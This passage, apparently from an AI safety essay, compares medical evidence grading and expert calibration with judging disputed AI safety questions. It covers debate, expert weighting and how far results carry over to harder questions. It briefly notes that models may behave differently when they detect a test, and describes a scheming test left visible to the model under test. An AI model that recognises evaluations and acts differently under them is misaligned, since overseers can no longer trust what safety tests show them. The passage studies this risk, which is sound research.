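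On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with collaboration and 49.2 percent with debate. The largest gain in any condition was 27.5 percentage points. The researchers could measure the benefit only because every question had a known answer. A developer who used collaboration on a question without a known answer would be assuming that the consultants fall into the agreement trap no more often than they did on the test questions.

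Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest, and they study only questions on which the two disagree and at least one is right. These assumptions exclude the cases that should worry a developer most. If both models learned the same mistake from the same literature, they would agree from the start, and the method would have no disagreement to resolve. This could happen often, since the language models tested on medical cases tended to share mistakes. The method also makes the result depend more on the consultants and less on the judge. This helps a weak judge, but it also means that the person who is supposed to provide oversight provides less of it.

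Even so, identifying the crux seems useful for human experts too. The doctors who disagree about the blood thinner might find that they differ only on how likely a second bleed is. The developer could then look for studies of that question. If they differ instead on how bad a bleed would be, the developer could ask the patient.

### Testing experts on questions that have answers

If nobody can check the disputed questions, a developer can test experts on similar questions that can be checked, then weight their judgments by the results. This is Cooke's approach, and it suits AI safety in one respect, because experiments can answer many questions quickly. A developer could ask researchers which of two training methods will reduce deception more on a benchmark, then try both. In the experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, each attempt trained a model for about half an hour on one chip. At two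 attempts per question, checking the 1,600 or so questions needed to measure one expert's accuracy precisely would take roughly 1,600 hours of computing. The expert would need about 270 hours at ten minutes per question, so the expert's time would probably be the larger obstacle.

Such a test would also reveal overconfidence. The TASTE researchers rated their own confidence and agreed more often when they were strongly confident, but nobody could check whether they were also right more often. On questions with known answers, a developer could check whether researchers who say they are 90 percent sure are right 90 percent of the time. If they are right only 70 percent of the time, the developer could lower the soft labels on the disputed questions accordingly.

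The main objection is that accuracy on questions with checkable answers may not transfer to questions without them. A researcher may predict benchmark results well because they know the benchmarks' quirks, but that knowledge doesn't help them judge whether a much stronger model is hiding its goals. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals can be expert at some of their tasks and not at others. Cooke's method did well on held-out questions, but those came from the same sets as the questions used to set the weights. A question that remains unanswered because nobody can safely run the experiment may differ from all of them.

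On the earlier panel of five weaker and four stronger experts, the best weights raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over equal votes, while reversed weights lowered it by 8.5. Suppose the test identifies the better group on answerable questions, and that this ranking either holds or reverses on the disputed ones. Weighting then beats equal votes only if the ranking has more than about an 86 percent chance of holding. If the two groups are equally accurate on the disputed questions, weighting does less damage than if the ranking reverses, but it still doesn't help.

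A developer can partly test whether the weights given to experts' judgments will carry over to questions no one can check. The developer could set the weights using easy questions and see whether they still help on harder ones, or set them using experiments on older models and check them against experiments on newer ones. Medical researchers could do the same by asking doctors about a disputed treatment before a trial's results are known. If the same experts do better each time, the developer has some reason to trust the weights on questions slightly beyond those anyone can answer. If the experts' ranking changes whenever the questions get harder, giving them equal votes is safer.

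Calibration therefore seems more useful for limiting a reward model's confidence than for choosing which experts it should learn from. Experts who are overconfident on easy questions are unlikely to be too cautious on hard ones. If they were, limiting confidence would only make the reward model less sure than it could be, whereas weighting the experts wrongly can make it favor the wrong side.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

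The medical profession can usually recover from its mistakes. Doctors used some cancer treatments for decades before a trial overturned them, and patients suffered, but the profession could still change course. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, a wrong judgment that an advanced AI is safe could do irreversible damage before anyone discovers the mistake. A rule that rarely produces false confidence may then be better than one that is right slightly more often on average.

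The subject also changes much faster. Stroke patients in 2009 had much the same bodies as stroke patients in 1990, so a good trial stays relevant for a long time. AI companies replace their models within months, and a finding about one model may not hold for the next. The experts' experience also goes out of date, which further weakens the case for seniority.

A model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a patient's blood clots the same way whether or not a trial is under way. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that stores a test for scheming in a file with "scheming" in its name, where the model under test could see it. A large, careful study of a model's behavior could therefore earn a high grade for its methods and still mislead. GRADE has no category for a subject that might recognize the experiment, although a grader could count that possibility as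 indirectness.

AI safety researchers may also depend on the systems they are judging. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps produce the evidence that the next one is safe. A mistake in one generation's reward model could therefore influence the research used to assess the next. Medicine has a similar problem when the same specialists run the trials and write the guidelines, but outsiders can still count the deaths among patients.

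In other ways, AI is easier to study than medicine. Researchers can copy a model, change one thing and compare the two versions thousands of times, which no doctor can do with a patient. They can also look inside a model for signs of what it has learned. Some disputes about AI may therefore continue only because nobody has turned them into an experiment yet. Medicine has many disputes that no trial will settle, such as how many false alarms from mammograms are worth accepting to prevent one death.
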